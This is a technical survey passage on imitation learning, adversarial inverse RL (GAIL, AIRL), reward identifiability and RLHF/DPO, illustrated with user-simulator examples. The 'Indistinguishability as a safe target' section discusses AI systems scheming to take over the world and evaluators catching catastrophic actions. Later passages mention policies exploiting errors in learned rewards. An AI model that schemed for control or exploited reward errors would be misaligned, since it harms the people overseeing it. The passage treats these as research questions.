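In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) separated the two goals unusually clearly in an experiment with language models. They described each response by eight features, including its length, its mix of topics, and another model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a simple discriminator to tell demonstrations from the policy's own responses using only these features, and alternated between updating the discriminator and training the policy with log D as its reward. For comparison, they trained another copy of the policy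 to maximise the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores directly.

The base model had 3 billion parameters, and the researchers measured how often each trained version beat it, leaving out ties. After cloning on 4,000 demonstrations, the model won 79.0% of comparisons. Adding adversarial training raised the figure to 85.8%. Maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores lowered it to 73.8%, so this gave worse responses than matching how the two qualities occurred in the demonstrations. Without cloning first, adversarial training reached only 72.1%, which suggests that matching eight features is useful for refining a cloned model but is a poor replacement for cloning. These results are weaker evidence about imitating humans because GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations and another AI model judged the responses.

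The same work shows that recognising demonstrations is different from recognising quality. Wiliński and colleagues trained two discriminators, one for adult audiences and one for children, to separate GPT-5.1's responses (the demonstrations) from those of a smaller model. The adult discriminator ranked a demonstration above a model response 83% of the time, and the children's discriminator 91% of the time. But when the two discriminators picked the best of 16 responses from the smaller model, their picks beat a random one only 58.2% of the time. The researchers suggest that the 16 candidates were often too alike for the choice to matter.

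### Imitation without recorded actions

Cloning requires the demonstrator's action in each state. A video of someone walking shows how the body moves but not the signals that move it. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2019) showed in *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* that a discriminator doesn't need the actions. Their method, GAIfO, gives the discriminator pairs of consecutive states (s, s′) instead of state-action pairs, and otherwise follows GAIL.

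The guarantee becomes weaker, because several policies can produce the same transitions. Torabi and colleagues accept this because they want the imitator's actions to have the same effects as the demonstrator's. Dropping the second state as well would lose too much information. Burnwal and colleagues give the example of an expert moving clockwise round a circle and an imitator moving anticlockwise. Both visit every point equally often, so a discriminator that saw only single states could not distinguish them.

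In simulated control tasks, GAIfO performed about as well as GAIL, which had access to the actions. When GAIfO learned from raw video, it fell short of the expert. A policy trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward, using the same kind of images, also fell short, which suggests that the images limited performance more than the missing actions did. Missing actions are hardly a problem in chat logs, because the next state contains the message the user sent.

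Roboticists still use these methods. *PDM* (2026) trains two policies for a legged robot at once, one to follow recorded motion and one to carry out tasks. A single discriminator rewards both, so that the robot keeps the recorded style of movement while it works.

### Indistinguishability as a safe target

Some alignment researchers see matching human behaviour as a route to safety as well as realism. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes the appeal of a system that copies its user, which is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". Such a system would not scheme to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place. A system that maximises a reward has no such limit, because the highest-scoring action may be one that no person would consider.

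Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* develops this into a training scheme based on generative adversarial networks. A human and an AI system both attempt a task, and an evaluator, also an AI system, guesses which produced each result. Christiano gives two reasons to expect this to be safe. First, the game scores the AI only on the evaluator's guesses, so the AI gets no reward for its effects on the outside world, and the human does all the planning about how to achieve the task. Second, a human is very unlikely to do something catastrophic, so an evaluator that can recognise a catastrophic action can treat it as near-certain proof that the AI was responsible. This gives the AI a reason to avoid such actions.

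The strength of that reason depends on the reward. Under GAIL's −log(1 − D), an action no human would take earns 0, only 0.69 less than an action the policy takes exactly as often as humans do. Under log D, the penalty for such an action has no limit. With either reward, the argument requires a discriminator that can detect dangerous actions, and one trained on everyday behaviour may have had no similar examples in its training data.

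Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend the view that imitation is safe in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They examine six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction, including one that Christiano himself made in 2016, and explain why they think each fails. Their conclusion is about supervised learning, which means cloning. It does not automatically apply to GAIL, which has the same target but searches during training for any behaviour that the discriminator classifies as human.

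Another objection is that imitation cannot take a machine beyond human ability. Christiano replies that the demonstrators can use AI systems, so the behaviour being copied can be far better than an unaided person's. He calls it an open question whether this would make full use of what AI systems can do.

### When the machine cannot do what the human does

Christiano considers a different problem more serious. People and machines have different abilities, so a machine usually cannot copy a person exactly, and the closest copy it can manage may be useless. In his example, a person stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. The other 5% of the time, the pile falls down. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as a person does.

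People want this robot to stack slowly and successfully, which no human demonstration shows. But failure scores better under GAIL's objective. Leaving aside the entropy bonus, the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human is 1.39 if the robot always stacks slowly, 1.32 if it also fails 5% of the time, and 1.19 if it always fails. The discriminator can always identify the robot when it stacks slowly, so D and the reward are both 0 for slow stacking. Failure earns a small reward even when the robot always fails. Reverse KL is infinite unless the robot always fails, and forward KL is infinite whatever the robot does.

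A user simulator is in a better position, because a language model can type anything a person can. But a small model may not be able to sustain a long technical exchange as an expert user would. Some real users give up early, so such a model might be most convincing if it did the same.

Christiano's remedy is for the human to complete the task while trying to make the evaluator classify the behaviour as the AI's. In the block example, the human would learn to stack slowly. In his video game example, human players sometimes collect a star that the AI cannot reach. The evaluator learns that collecting a star means "human", so the AI chases stars and scores few points, though it could have scored as well as the human. If the human stops collecting stars, the evaluator has to learn another way to tell them apart.

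This works only for tasks that the human and the AI can both complete in ways the evaluator cannot tell apart, which may be far fewer than either can complete alone. If the human can only walk and the AI can only crawl, they have no common way to move. The procedure also takes a lot of human work, and the human has to understand how the evaluator tells them apart. It does not help when the human behaviour has already been recorded, as in chat logs.

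*Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues, 2026) reweights the demonstrations without altering them. People showed a four-legged robot how to reach and pick up an object, deliberately including motions that were too fast or tilted too far for it. During training, a second model learned to reconstruct the robot's own movements. When it reconstructed part of a demonstration badly, that part was probably beyond the robot's abilities and received less weight in the discriminator's training. In simulation, with the object in random positions, success rose from 35% with ordinary GAIfO to 86%. On the real robot, it rose from 20% to 80% in ten trials of each method.

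This is a large improvement, but it depends on some of the successful demonstrations being feasible. None are feasible in the block example, so giving less weight to three-second stacking would leave mostly failures, and the robot would learn to imitate them even more closely.

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano concludes that this problem prevents mimicry from guaranteeing that a system will never do what the user wouldn't do, because the outcome depends on how the system approximates a goal it cannot reach. He considers it sensible to fall back on maximising either a reward inferred from the demonstrations or a person's rating of how well the system's actions reproduce the intended behaviour.

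## The case for recovering a reward from demonstrations

The usual argument for inferring a reward, as in Christiano's fallback, is that the reward stays useful when the world changes. A policy records what to do in each situation, and those actions may stop working if someone moves a wall or a robot loses the use of a leg. Anyone who knows the demonstrator's goal can then use reinforcement learning to find new actions that achieve it. In *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018) prefer learning a reward to direct imitation whenever possible, because a reward is the most complete description of what the demonstrator intends.

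Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 warning. People adapt their decisions to their circumstances, so a model fitted to their behaviour under one economic policy can fail under another. User simulators have the same problem whenever a developer changes the assistant. Suppose users repeat their instructions in every message because the old assistant forgets them. A simulator cloned from those logs would keep repeating instructions to an assistant that remembers them. If the simulator instead had the users' reward (they want the instructions followed and dislike typing), retraining it with the new assistant would remove the habit.

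GAIL's discriminator ends at 0.5 everywhere, so it leaves no reward to retrain on. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) introduced AIRL in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to recover a reward that still works when the environment changes.

### One behaviour, many rewards

The main obstacle is that different rewards can produce the same behaviour. Reward shaping is the best-known way to construct them. It replaces a reward r with

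r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and Φ, the potential, is any function of the state. A trajectory gains a state's potential on arrival and loses it again on leaving. These terms cancel, so all trajectories from the same starting state change by the same amount and the best policy stays the same. Fu and colleagues cite a 1999 proof by Ng, Harada and Russell that, without knowledge of the dynamics, no other added term is sure to have this property.

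Suppose a user in state A has just received an unhelpful answer. Leaving now is worth 0.5 to them. Rephrasing is worth nothing in itself but leads to state B, where the assistant gives the right answer, worth 1. Take γ = 1, and shape the reward with Φ(B) = 0.9 and a potential of zero everywhere else:

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At A, leave | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| At A, rephrase | 0 | 0.9 |
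| At B, get the answer | 1 | 0.1 |
| Total for leaving | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total for rephrasing | 1 | 1 |
| Total for rephrasing if B's payoff is blocked | 0 | 0.9 |

Rephrasing is best under both rewards, and by the same margin, so watching this user could never show which one is correct. If a new assistant crashes at B before giving the answer, the user should leave under the true reward. But rephrasing still looks better under the shaped reward, stored as a number for each state and action, because the 0.9 was credited ahead of time for an answer that no longer comes.

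### How AIRL works

AIRL alternates between training a discriminator and training a policy, as GAIL does. The difference is that its discriminator contains the policy's own action probabilities:

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)).

The algorithm already knows π(a|s), so the discriminator only has to learn f. The policy's reward is

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s,a) − log π(a|s).

The second term, averaged over the policy's own behaviour, is a bonus for randomness. The policy therefore maximises f plus that bonus, which is the objective the demonstrator is assumed to maximise in maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning.

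Suppose people rephrase with probability 0.8 and complain with probability 0.2, while the policy does each half the time. If f has already reached its final values of log 0.8 = −0.22 for rephrasing and log 0.2 = −1.61 for complaining, then D is 0.62 for rephrasing and 0.29 for complaining. The policy's rewards are 0.47 and −0.92, so it learns to rephrase more. Once the policy matches people, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0 for both actions, which is as uninformative as in GAIL. But f is still −0.22 and −1.61, so it still gives rephrasing the higher score.

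What is left over is the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the state's overall value. In the maximum causal entropy model, a person chooses each action with probability proportional to exp Q(s,a), where Q is the total they can expect from that action onwards, including the bonus for randomness. Setting V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a), with the sum over actions, gives

log π_H(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = A(s,a).

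Since D = 0.5 means exp f = π_H, an unrestricted f converges to this advantage.

The advantage is therefore a valid reward, but it transfers poorly to other settings. It contains the log-probability of each human action, the same information as a perfect cloned policy. It is also a shaped reward, with V as the potential. If the user at state A chooses as this model assumes, the advantage is −0.97 for leaving and −0.47 for rephrasing. Someone who applied these numbers to the new assistant would still predict rephrasing.

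Fu and colleagues therefore split f into two parts:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The function g is the reward to keep, and h is there to absorb the shaping and is discarded after training. Because g depends only on the current state, it cannot store a preference for rephrasing over leaving at A. Any such preference has to come from the states the two actions lead to. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward r depends only on the state, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), where V is the value function. This has the same form as f, with g in place of r and h in place of V.

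### The conditions for recovering the true reward

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward *disentangled* if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under a whole set of possible dynamics. They prove two theorems about such rewards.

- Theorem 5.1 assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and that the dynamics are *decomposable*. If inverse reinforcement learning then finds a state-only reward that gives the right policy in the training environment, that reward is disentangled for all dynamics.
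- Theorem 5.2 is a converse. A reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must depend only on the state.

Two states are linked if some third state can lead to either of them in one step. Dynamics are decomposable if chains of such links connect every pair of states. The proof of Theorem 5.1 uses this condition to limit leftover shaping, which has to add γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) to the reward, where Φ is the potential and the expectation is over the next state. If the reward is state-only, this addition must be the same for every action, so Φ must be equal at all the states that s can lead to. The links extend this equality to every state, so the shaping only adds a constant to the reward.

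A third result, for AIRL itself, is that if the environment is also deterministic and training finds the best possible f, then g equals the true reward and h equals the true value function, each up to a constant. This result doesn't cover conversations with an assistant or most driving, because neither is deterministic.

### Does the reward transfer?

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward, and when the researchers changed the dynamics and trained a new policy on that reward, the policy was optimal. When g could also depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage instead, and the retrained policy was barely better than random.

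The next tests used two simulated control tasks. In one, a point has to reach a goal in a maze where the way round the wall moves from the left in training to the right in the test. Only state-only AIRL reached the goal consistently. GAIL's policy scored −29.9, and with the other rewards the point went back along the old path, which was now blocked. An earlier method that applied a similar discriminator to whole trajectories scored about −41.

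In the other task, a four-legged robot called the ant learns to run. The researchers then shrank and disabled two of its legs, so it had to turn round and crawl. Qureshi and colleagues repeated both tests:

| Carried over to the disabled ant | Score in Fu and colleagues | Score in Qureshi and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GAIL's policy | −58.8 | Not tested |
| AIRL's reward, using state and action | Did not move forward | 46.1 |
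| AIRL's reward, using state only | 130.3 | 175.5 |
| The true reward | 315.5 | 432.7 |

The GAIL policy had run almost perfectly before the injury, so its failure afterwards supports the argument that policies transfer less well than rewards. But in both studies, training on the recovered reward achieved only about 41% of the score achieved with the true reward. The recovered reward came closer in the maze, where Qureshi and colleagues report scores of −8.1 for the state-only reward, −19.3 for the version that also used actions, and −5.0 for the true reward.

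Qureshi and colleagues blame the ant's low score on the state-only restriction. The true reward for running includes a penalty for forceful movements, which a function of the state alone cannot express. Ants trained on the recovered reward moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over. Their own method scored 348.4. It lets the reward depend on the action and adds a bonus for reaching states where the robot has more influence over what happens next. Theorem 5.2 doesn't rule this out, because the true reward here depends on actions too.

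The restriction also makes plain imitation worse. When the environment stays the same, AIRL with an unrestricted reward performs about as well as GAIL. On the HalfCheetah running task, Fu and colleagues found that state-only AIRL scored 892, compared with 1,840 for the unrestricted version. In Qureshi and colleagues' experiments, the scores were 121 and 1,826. The unrestricted version's reward transfers badly, however, so using AIRL to learn a transferable reward can mean accepting poor imitation.

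The discriminator always trains against the current policy, so it can lose the reward signal it gave earlier policies. Fu and colleagues found that this made rewards taken from the end of training hard to optimise from scratch. They reduced the problem by also training the discriminator on behaviour from the previous 20 rounds.

Two later papers, *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhou and Zhou, 2024), argue that the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm explains much of AIRL's poor transfer. Both test transfer on three changes of maze, the disabled ant, and an ant with legs twice as long. They recover the reward with PPO, which learns only from the current policy's actions, and then train the new policy with SAC, which reuses old experience and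 explores more. In all five tests, the new policy scored close to one trained with SAC on the true reward. Recovering the reward with SAC gave poor results. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tried rewards saved at six points late in training, and all six worked.

This is the best evidence that AIRL's rewards can transfer, although every test uses a maze or a simulated ant. The explanation is less settled. One paper attributes the problem to the bonus for randomness that SAC adds to its objective, and the other attributes it to the noise from learning on old experience. The first explanation is hard to reconcile with AIRL's derivation, which includes such a bonus. An algorithm that reuses experience without the bonus could have distinguished between the two explanations, but the one Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried had vanishing gradients during imitation.

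*oIRL* (2020) reports much worse transfer for AIRL, with a score of −11.6 on the long-legged ant against 142.9 for the true reward. However, it transferred the trained policy without retraining it, so the result is weak evidence about the reward AIRL learned.

### What demonstrations can identify

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which rewards fit a given policy. They assume unlimited data and a person who maximises reward plus λ times the randomness of their choices. For any function v of the state, the reward

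λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

makes the observed policy optimal, and v is then the person's value function. No other rewards do. With 16 states and 4 actions, as in the small test environments above, a reward has 64 entries. The policy determines 48 of them, and the other 16 are free, one for each state. Unrestricted AIRL sets v to zero, which amounts to treating the person as someone with no interest in the future.

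Assuming a state-only reward removes much of this freedom, but it is a substantive claim about the person. Cao and colleagues show that many policies have no state-only reward that explains them. They also find AIRL's condition incomplete because it does not clearly state the role of the available actions. In their corrected version, decomposability is enough if the environment is deterministic. Otherwise, there must also be at least as many actions with independent effects as there are possible next states.

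Conversations fail this second requirement, because each message a user might send can get many different replies. Suppose the assistant answers a question plainly half the time and with a joke half the time. One reward gives users 0 for either reply. Another gives 1 for a joke and −1 for a plain answer. Asking is worth 0 on average under both, so both predict the same number of questions. What users write afterwards doesn't help distinguish the two, since they have already received the reward for the reply. (A real user might write "very funny", but in the model, messages are only a means to future reward, not reports of feelings.) The two rewards make different predictions for a new assistant that always jokes.

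Zhang, Zhou and Zhou give a more optimistic condition for recovering the reward. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving between states under the best policy, and I the identity matrix. They argue that AIRL recovers the reward up to a constant if P − I has rank one less than the number of states, and they prove that large random matrices almost always have this property. But an example from Cao and colleagues shows that the condition is not sufficient. If a person has only one action in each state, and every state can lead to every other, P − I has the required rank, but watching that person reveals nothing about what they want because they have no choices. This theorem therefore doesn't support the good transfer results in mazes.

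A second environment helps more. Cao and colleagues prove that if two people share a reward but discount the future differently, or face different enough dynamics, their policies together determine the reward up to a constant. In the example with states A and B, seeing what users do once the answer is blocked would be enough to reject the shaped reward. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the reward remains ambiguous even with a second environment if one potential in the first and another in the second lead to the same shaped reward.

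Chat logs that cover both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 provide two such environments. But the theorem requires both groups of users to have the same reward, and people who choose the stronger model may want different things from it. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) has the same requirement in a similar setting. Small errors in the estimated policies also become large errors in the reward if the two assistants behave alike.

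A known deadline can have a similar effect. Kim and colleagues showed in 2021 that demonstrations of a task with a fixed end can identify a reward that doesn't change over time, and Cao and colleagues extend that result. On the last step, the only future reward left is a final one that the observer already knows. Comparing late choices with earlier ones then separates immediate reward from expected future reward. The environment also has to be varied enough, and conversations rarely have a fixed last message.

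### When people are not noisy optimisers

All of these results assume that the observer knows how people turn their wants into actions. In the standard model, everyone makes random mistakes to the same degree in every situation. Bui, Mai and Jaillet (2022), in *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of taxi drivers, who may choose more carefully in some parts of a city than in others. Their method learns a separate level of randomness μ(s) for each state along with the reward.

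This is more realistic, but it adds another unknown, μ. If users rephrase 80% of the time and complain 20%, the model implies that rephrasing is worth μ log 4, or 1.39μ, more to them than complaining. The same percentages could come from users who choose carefully and have a slight preference, or from users who choose carelessly and have a strong one.

People also make systematic mistakes, which are harder to handle than random ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions. Any behaviour then has several explanations. The user who usually rephrases might be trying, imperfectly, to get what they want. They might equally want the opposite and be consistently bad at getting it, or want nothing and just act this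 way. More data cannot help, because all three explanations predict the same actions. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that preferring simple explanations does not help, because the absurd ones can be about as simple as any other. An observer therefore has to make assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

Ordinary assumptions about people rule out the absurd explanations. Milder errors in the model are more worrying because they may go unnoticed. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) analyses how far people can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward is wrong.

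For example, suppose an impatient user values the right answer at 1, but counts anything one message away at only 0.4 of its value. Rephrasing is then worth 0.4 and leaving is worth 0.5, so they usually leave. An observer who assumes no discounting (γ = 1) would conclude that the answer is worth less than 0.5 to them. This model fits the logs perfectly, but it would wrongly predict that the user would still leave if a better assistant offered the answer straight away.

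### What to use a recovered reward for

A recovered reward is safest to use for predicting how people would behave after a limited change, which is also the use that motivates the approach. A developer can check these predictions by fitting the reward to conversations with one assistant and testing it on conversations with another. The developer should run the same test on a cloned simulator, because the recovered reward is only worth the extra work if it predicts the new behaviour better. Retraining also has to keep the level of randomness assumed when inferring the reward. A simulator that only maximised the reward would rephrase every time, unlike any real group of users.

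Treating individual reward values as a description of what people care about is riskier. In the shaped reward above, the 0.9 for rephrasing reflects the answer that follows, but it could be mistaken for a fondness for rephrasing itself. Theorem 5.1 rules out this misreading only in environments that meet its conditions, which conversations don't.

The case is weakest when the recovered reward is to be the goal of a powerful optimiser, as in Christiano's fallback. The demonstrations constrain the reward only in situations people reached, and even there only if the model of their mistakes is right. A powerful optimiser may reach situations the demonstrations don't cover. Some of the missing information is easy to get in other ways. For example, a developer can find out whether users prefer the joke or the plain answer by showing them both and asking.

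## The case for learning a reward from human comparisons

When users see a joke and a plain answer and say which they prefer, their choice can settle a question that recordings of their behaviour leave open. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) uses such comparisons to train neural networks. People see two behaviours and choose one, a model learns a reward that predicts their choices, and reinforcement learning trains a policy on that reward.

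### From choices to a policy

The reward usually comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of choice from 1952:

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(R₁ − R₂), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two behaviours. When the rewards are equal, people choose each behaviour half the time. When one behaviour's reward is higher by 1, people choose it about 73% of the time, and when it is higher by 2, about 88% of the time. Fitting the reward means adjusting it until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. If people choose the joke 80% of the time, its fitted reward is higher by log 4, or about 1.39.

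The model treats all raters as one person. If half the raters love jokes and half hate them, the fitted difference in reward between responses with and without jokes is zero, as it would be if nobody cared. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that pooled judgements can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no reward can fit.

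RLHF then looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here x is the conversation so far, y is the reply, and π_ref is the policy before this stage, usually a cloned one. The KL penalty, with strength β, keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the learned reward is accurate. It also stops the policy from giving the same high-scoring reply every time. The best policy has an exact formula:

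π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the cloned policy jokes 10% of the time. With a reward difference of 1.39, the new policy jokes 31% of the time at β = 1, 64% at β = 0.5 and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1. With a weak penalty, a preference that people express four times in five becomes something the policy does almost every time.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the formula for r:

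r(x,y) = β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. That leaves

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(β log[π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)]),

which contains only the policy and its starting point. DPO adjusts the policy until this expression predicts people's choices. In the example with β = 1, the policy that jokes 31% of the time has made jokes 3.08 times as likely as before and plain answers 0.77 times as likely. The first factor is four times the second, so the policy predicts that people choose the joke 80% of the time, which they do.

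### Learning what nobody can demonstrate

The strongest argument for comparisons is that people can often recognise good behaviour they couldn't produce themselves. Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. A backflip would be hard to demonstrate by controlling the robot's joints, and it was unclear how to write a reward for it. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright each time.

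"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested the method on tasks with a known score, which was hidden from the learner. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and usually chose the better one within five seconds. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons produced results close to those of training on the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, the learner matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but on Qbert it never got past the first level. The contractors kept judging throughout training, partly to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the learned reward.

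A learner that optimises a reward can also surpass its demonstrators. Suppose one programmer in twenty fixes a certain bug correctly. An assistant that cloned these programmers perfectly would also fix it 5% of the time. If people shown a correct and an incorrect fix choose the correct one 95% of the time, the reward difference is log 19, or 2.94. With β = 0.5, the best policy fixes the bug 95% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues make this argument for coding assistants, which should understand common mistakes but write code like the best programmers in their training data. The argument depends on whether the raters can tell the fixes apart.

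In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) combined demonstrations with comparisons on nine games. Their learner first cloned an expert game tester, then trained on a reward fitted to comparisons. About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation on seven games. On Pong and Enduro, the learner reached superhuman scores, which even perfect imitation of a person could not achieve.

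The demonstrations helped too, typically halving the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. On Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the learner made no progress from comparisons alone. Both games require a lot of exploration, and a learner that never gets anywhere interesting gives people little to compare. Comparisons are also a slow way to communicate. The researchers estimate that they provide only a few hundred bits of information per person per hour.

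Most of the judgements in this study came from a program that preferred whichever clip had the higher game score. Real people's judgements did about as well in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The study therefore supports the claim that optimising a learned reward can beat imitation more strongly than the claim that ordinary raters can supply a good enough reward.

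### Approval and behaviour

Rafailov and colleagues give another example of what an assistant should not copy. If half of all people believe a misconception, an assistant should not assert it in half of its answers, though a simulator of those people should. Comparisons measure what people approve of, which differs from the behaviour recorded in demonstrations wherever people are rude, brief or mistaken.

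Suppose that after a failed code fix, 10% of real users write a detailed message with the full error and their software version, and 90% write "still broken". A simulator built by prompting a chatbot writes the detailed message half the time. A developer collects comparisons to improve it, and can ask raters either of two questions:

| Question to raters | Choose the detailed message | Reward for detailed minus reward for brief | Simulator writes detailed messages after training (β = 1) |
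| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which message is better? | 90% | +2.20 | 90% |
| Which message did a real user write? | 10% | −2.20 | 10% |

The first question makes the simulator much less realistic, even though the raters answered sensibly and the training worked perfectly. The second reproduces the human proportions exactly.

That match is not a coincidence of the numbers. Let p(y) be the probability that a real user writes message y, and q(y) the probability that the simulator does. If each pair contains one real and one simulated message in random order, the probability that the first is the real one is

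p(y₁)q(y₂) / [p(y₁)q(y₂) + q(y₁)p(y₂)] = σ(log[p(y₁)/q(y₁)] − log[p(y₂)/q(y₂)]).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with the reward log(p/q). For the best possible discriminator D, this reward equals log D − log(1 − D), which is the reward AIRL gives its policy. With q as the starting policy and β = 1, the formula for the best policy gives q × (p/q), which is p. Learning a reward by asking which message is human therefore amounts to imitation.

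The table assumes perfect raters for the second question. Real raters may have wrong ideas about how users write, and might mistake "still broken" for a machine's message. But the developer already knows which message came from the logs, so a classifier can learn from those labels without raters.

The experiments on games and robots show how much the instructions matter. In Enduro, a racing game in which the player normally tries to overtake other cars, Christiano and colleagues judged clips by how well the car kept level with them. After about 1,300 comparisons, the agent drove alongside other cars for much of the game. For a task with a four-legged robot, they told contractors to prefer clips in which the robot was "standing upright". Those judgements led to clearly better results than judgements generated from the task's true reward.

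### What comparisons reveal about the reward

Comparisons can also resolve some of the ambiguity that demonstrations leave. In the earlier example, where rephrasing takes a user from state A to the right answer at state B, the true and shaped rewards predict the same behaviour. Whether comparisons can separate the two depends on what people compare:

| Comparison | True reward | Shaped reward | Choose the second option |
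| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave, or rephrase and get the answer | 0.5 against 1 | 0.5 against 1 | 62% under both |
| Rephrase (A to B), or get the answer (B to the end) | 0 against 1 | 0.9 against 0.1 | 73% if the true reward is right, 31% if the shaped one is |

Comparing whole conversations reveals nothing, because the totals are equal. Comparing the two segments tells the rewards apart.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that comparisons of whole trajectories cannot detect reward shaping if the potential is the same in every starting state. They also cannot determine rewards for transitions that no trajectory reaches. Comparisons of segments, however, determine the reward of every transition that can occur.

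In the joke example, either kind of comparison would show whether users like jokes or don't care. A rater would choose the joke over a plain answer 50% of the time if both are worth 0, and 88% of the time if the joke is worth 1 and the plain answer −1.

These theorems assume unlimited comparisons, segments of any length, and raters whose mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The mistakes are useful because how often raters choose the worse option shows how much worse it is. A rater who never made a mistake would choose the answer over rephrasing whether the difference in reward was 0.1 or 10.

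The segments are usually the same length. Adding a constant to the reward at every step then changes both totals equally, so the comparisons cannot determine that constant. Christiano and colleagues set the average reward to zero, which is safe in their experiments because they removed every way for an episode to end early. The constant matters in a conversation that the user can leave, since a simulator that received a small positive reward for every message would learn to keep talking.

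RLHF for chatbots usually compares complete replies to the same prompt. As Rafailov and colleagues note, the reward can then be shifted by any amount that depends only on the prompt and still fit the comparisons equally well. Such shifts never change the best policy for those prompts, but because of them the learned reward cannot be used to tell whether users are happier in one conversation than in another.

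The theorems also make an assumption that is harder to check, that raters judge only what happens within a segment, but people tend to consider where it is leading. In the ordinary version of Enduro, contractors favoured any progress towards passing another car, which helped because passing cars by chance is hard. Ibarz and colleagues found that the same tendency did harm in other games. Their raters favoured clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the resulting reward trapped the player in repetitive, useless behaviour. Similarly, a rater who credits rephrasing for the answer it will bring would produce the shaped reward.

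### Can a learned reward add anything to the data?

In principle, it looks better to train a model directly on human comparisons, as DPO does, than to learn a reward from them first, as RLHF does. Scoring a model's sampled replies with a learned reward adds no new human judgements, and the reward may have lost some of the information in the original ones.

Swamy and colleagues make this precise. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly those rewards that are the log-probability of a reply under some policy the language model could learn. The best-fitting reward is then log π̂ for some such policy π̂. Reinforcement learning with a bonus for randomness gives the policy proportional to exp(log π̂), which is π̂. Fitting the policy directly also gives π̂. With a KL penalty in place of the bonus, RLHF gives the same answer as DPO if the language model can represent the best policies. Both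 results require perfect optimisation.

Yet learning a reward model first usually works better. In their experiments on summarising text, the researchers trained a policy and a reward model from the same checkpoint on the same comparisons. They trained one version of the policy directly on the comparisons with DPO. They had the other generate 25 summaries for each prompt, used the reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained it on that pair, also with DPO. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher.

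They tested several explanations and found evidence that none fully explained the advantage. For example, nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the result, so the advantage did not come simply from more training data. They favour the explanation that checking is easier than generating. A rule for recognising a good summary may be much simpler than a rule for writing one, so a neural network can learn it from fewer examples. Reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are best for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the comparisons by chance.

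Two further tests support this. The first limited summaries to two words, which makes writing one hardly more complicated than checking it, and the advantage shrank to about one percentage point. The second scored summaries by how many words they shared, in order, with a reference summary. Checking a summary then requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it out. The advantage disappeared, although the policy still had room to improve. The second test is more convincing, because two-word summaries may leave less room for any method to improve. Both tests used the same task, and Swamy and colleagues say only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

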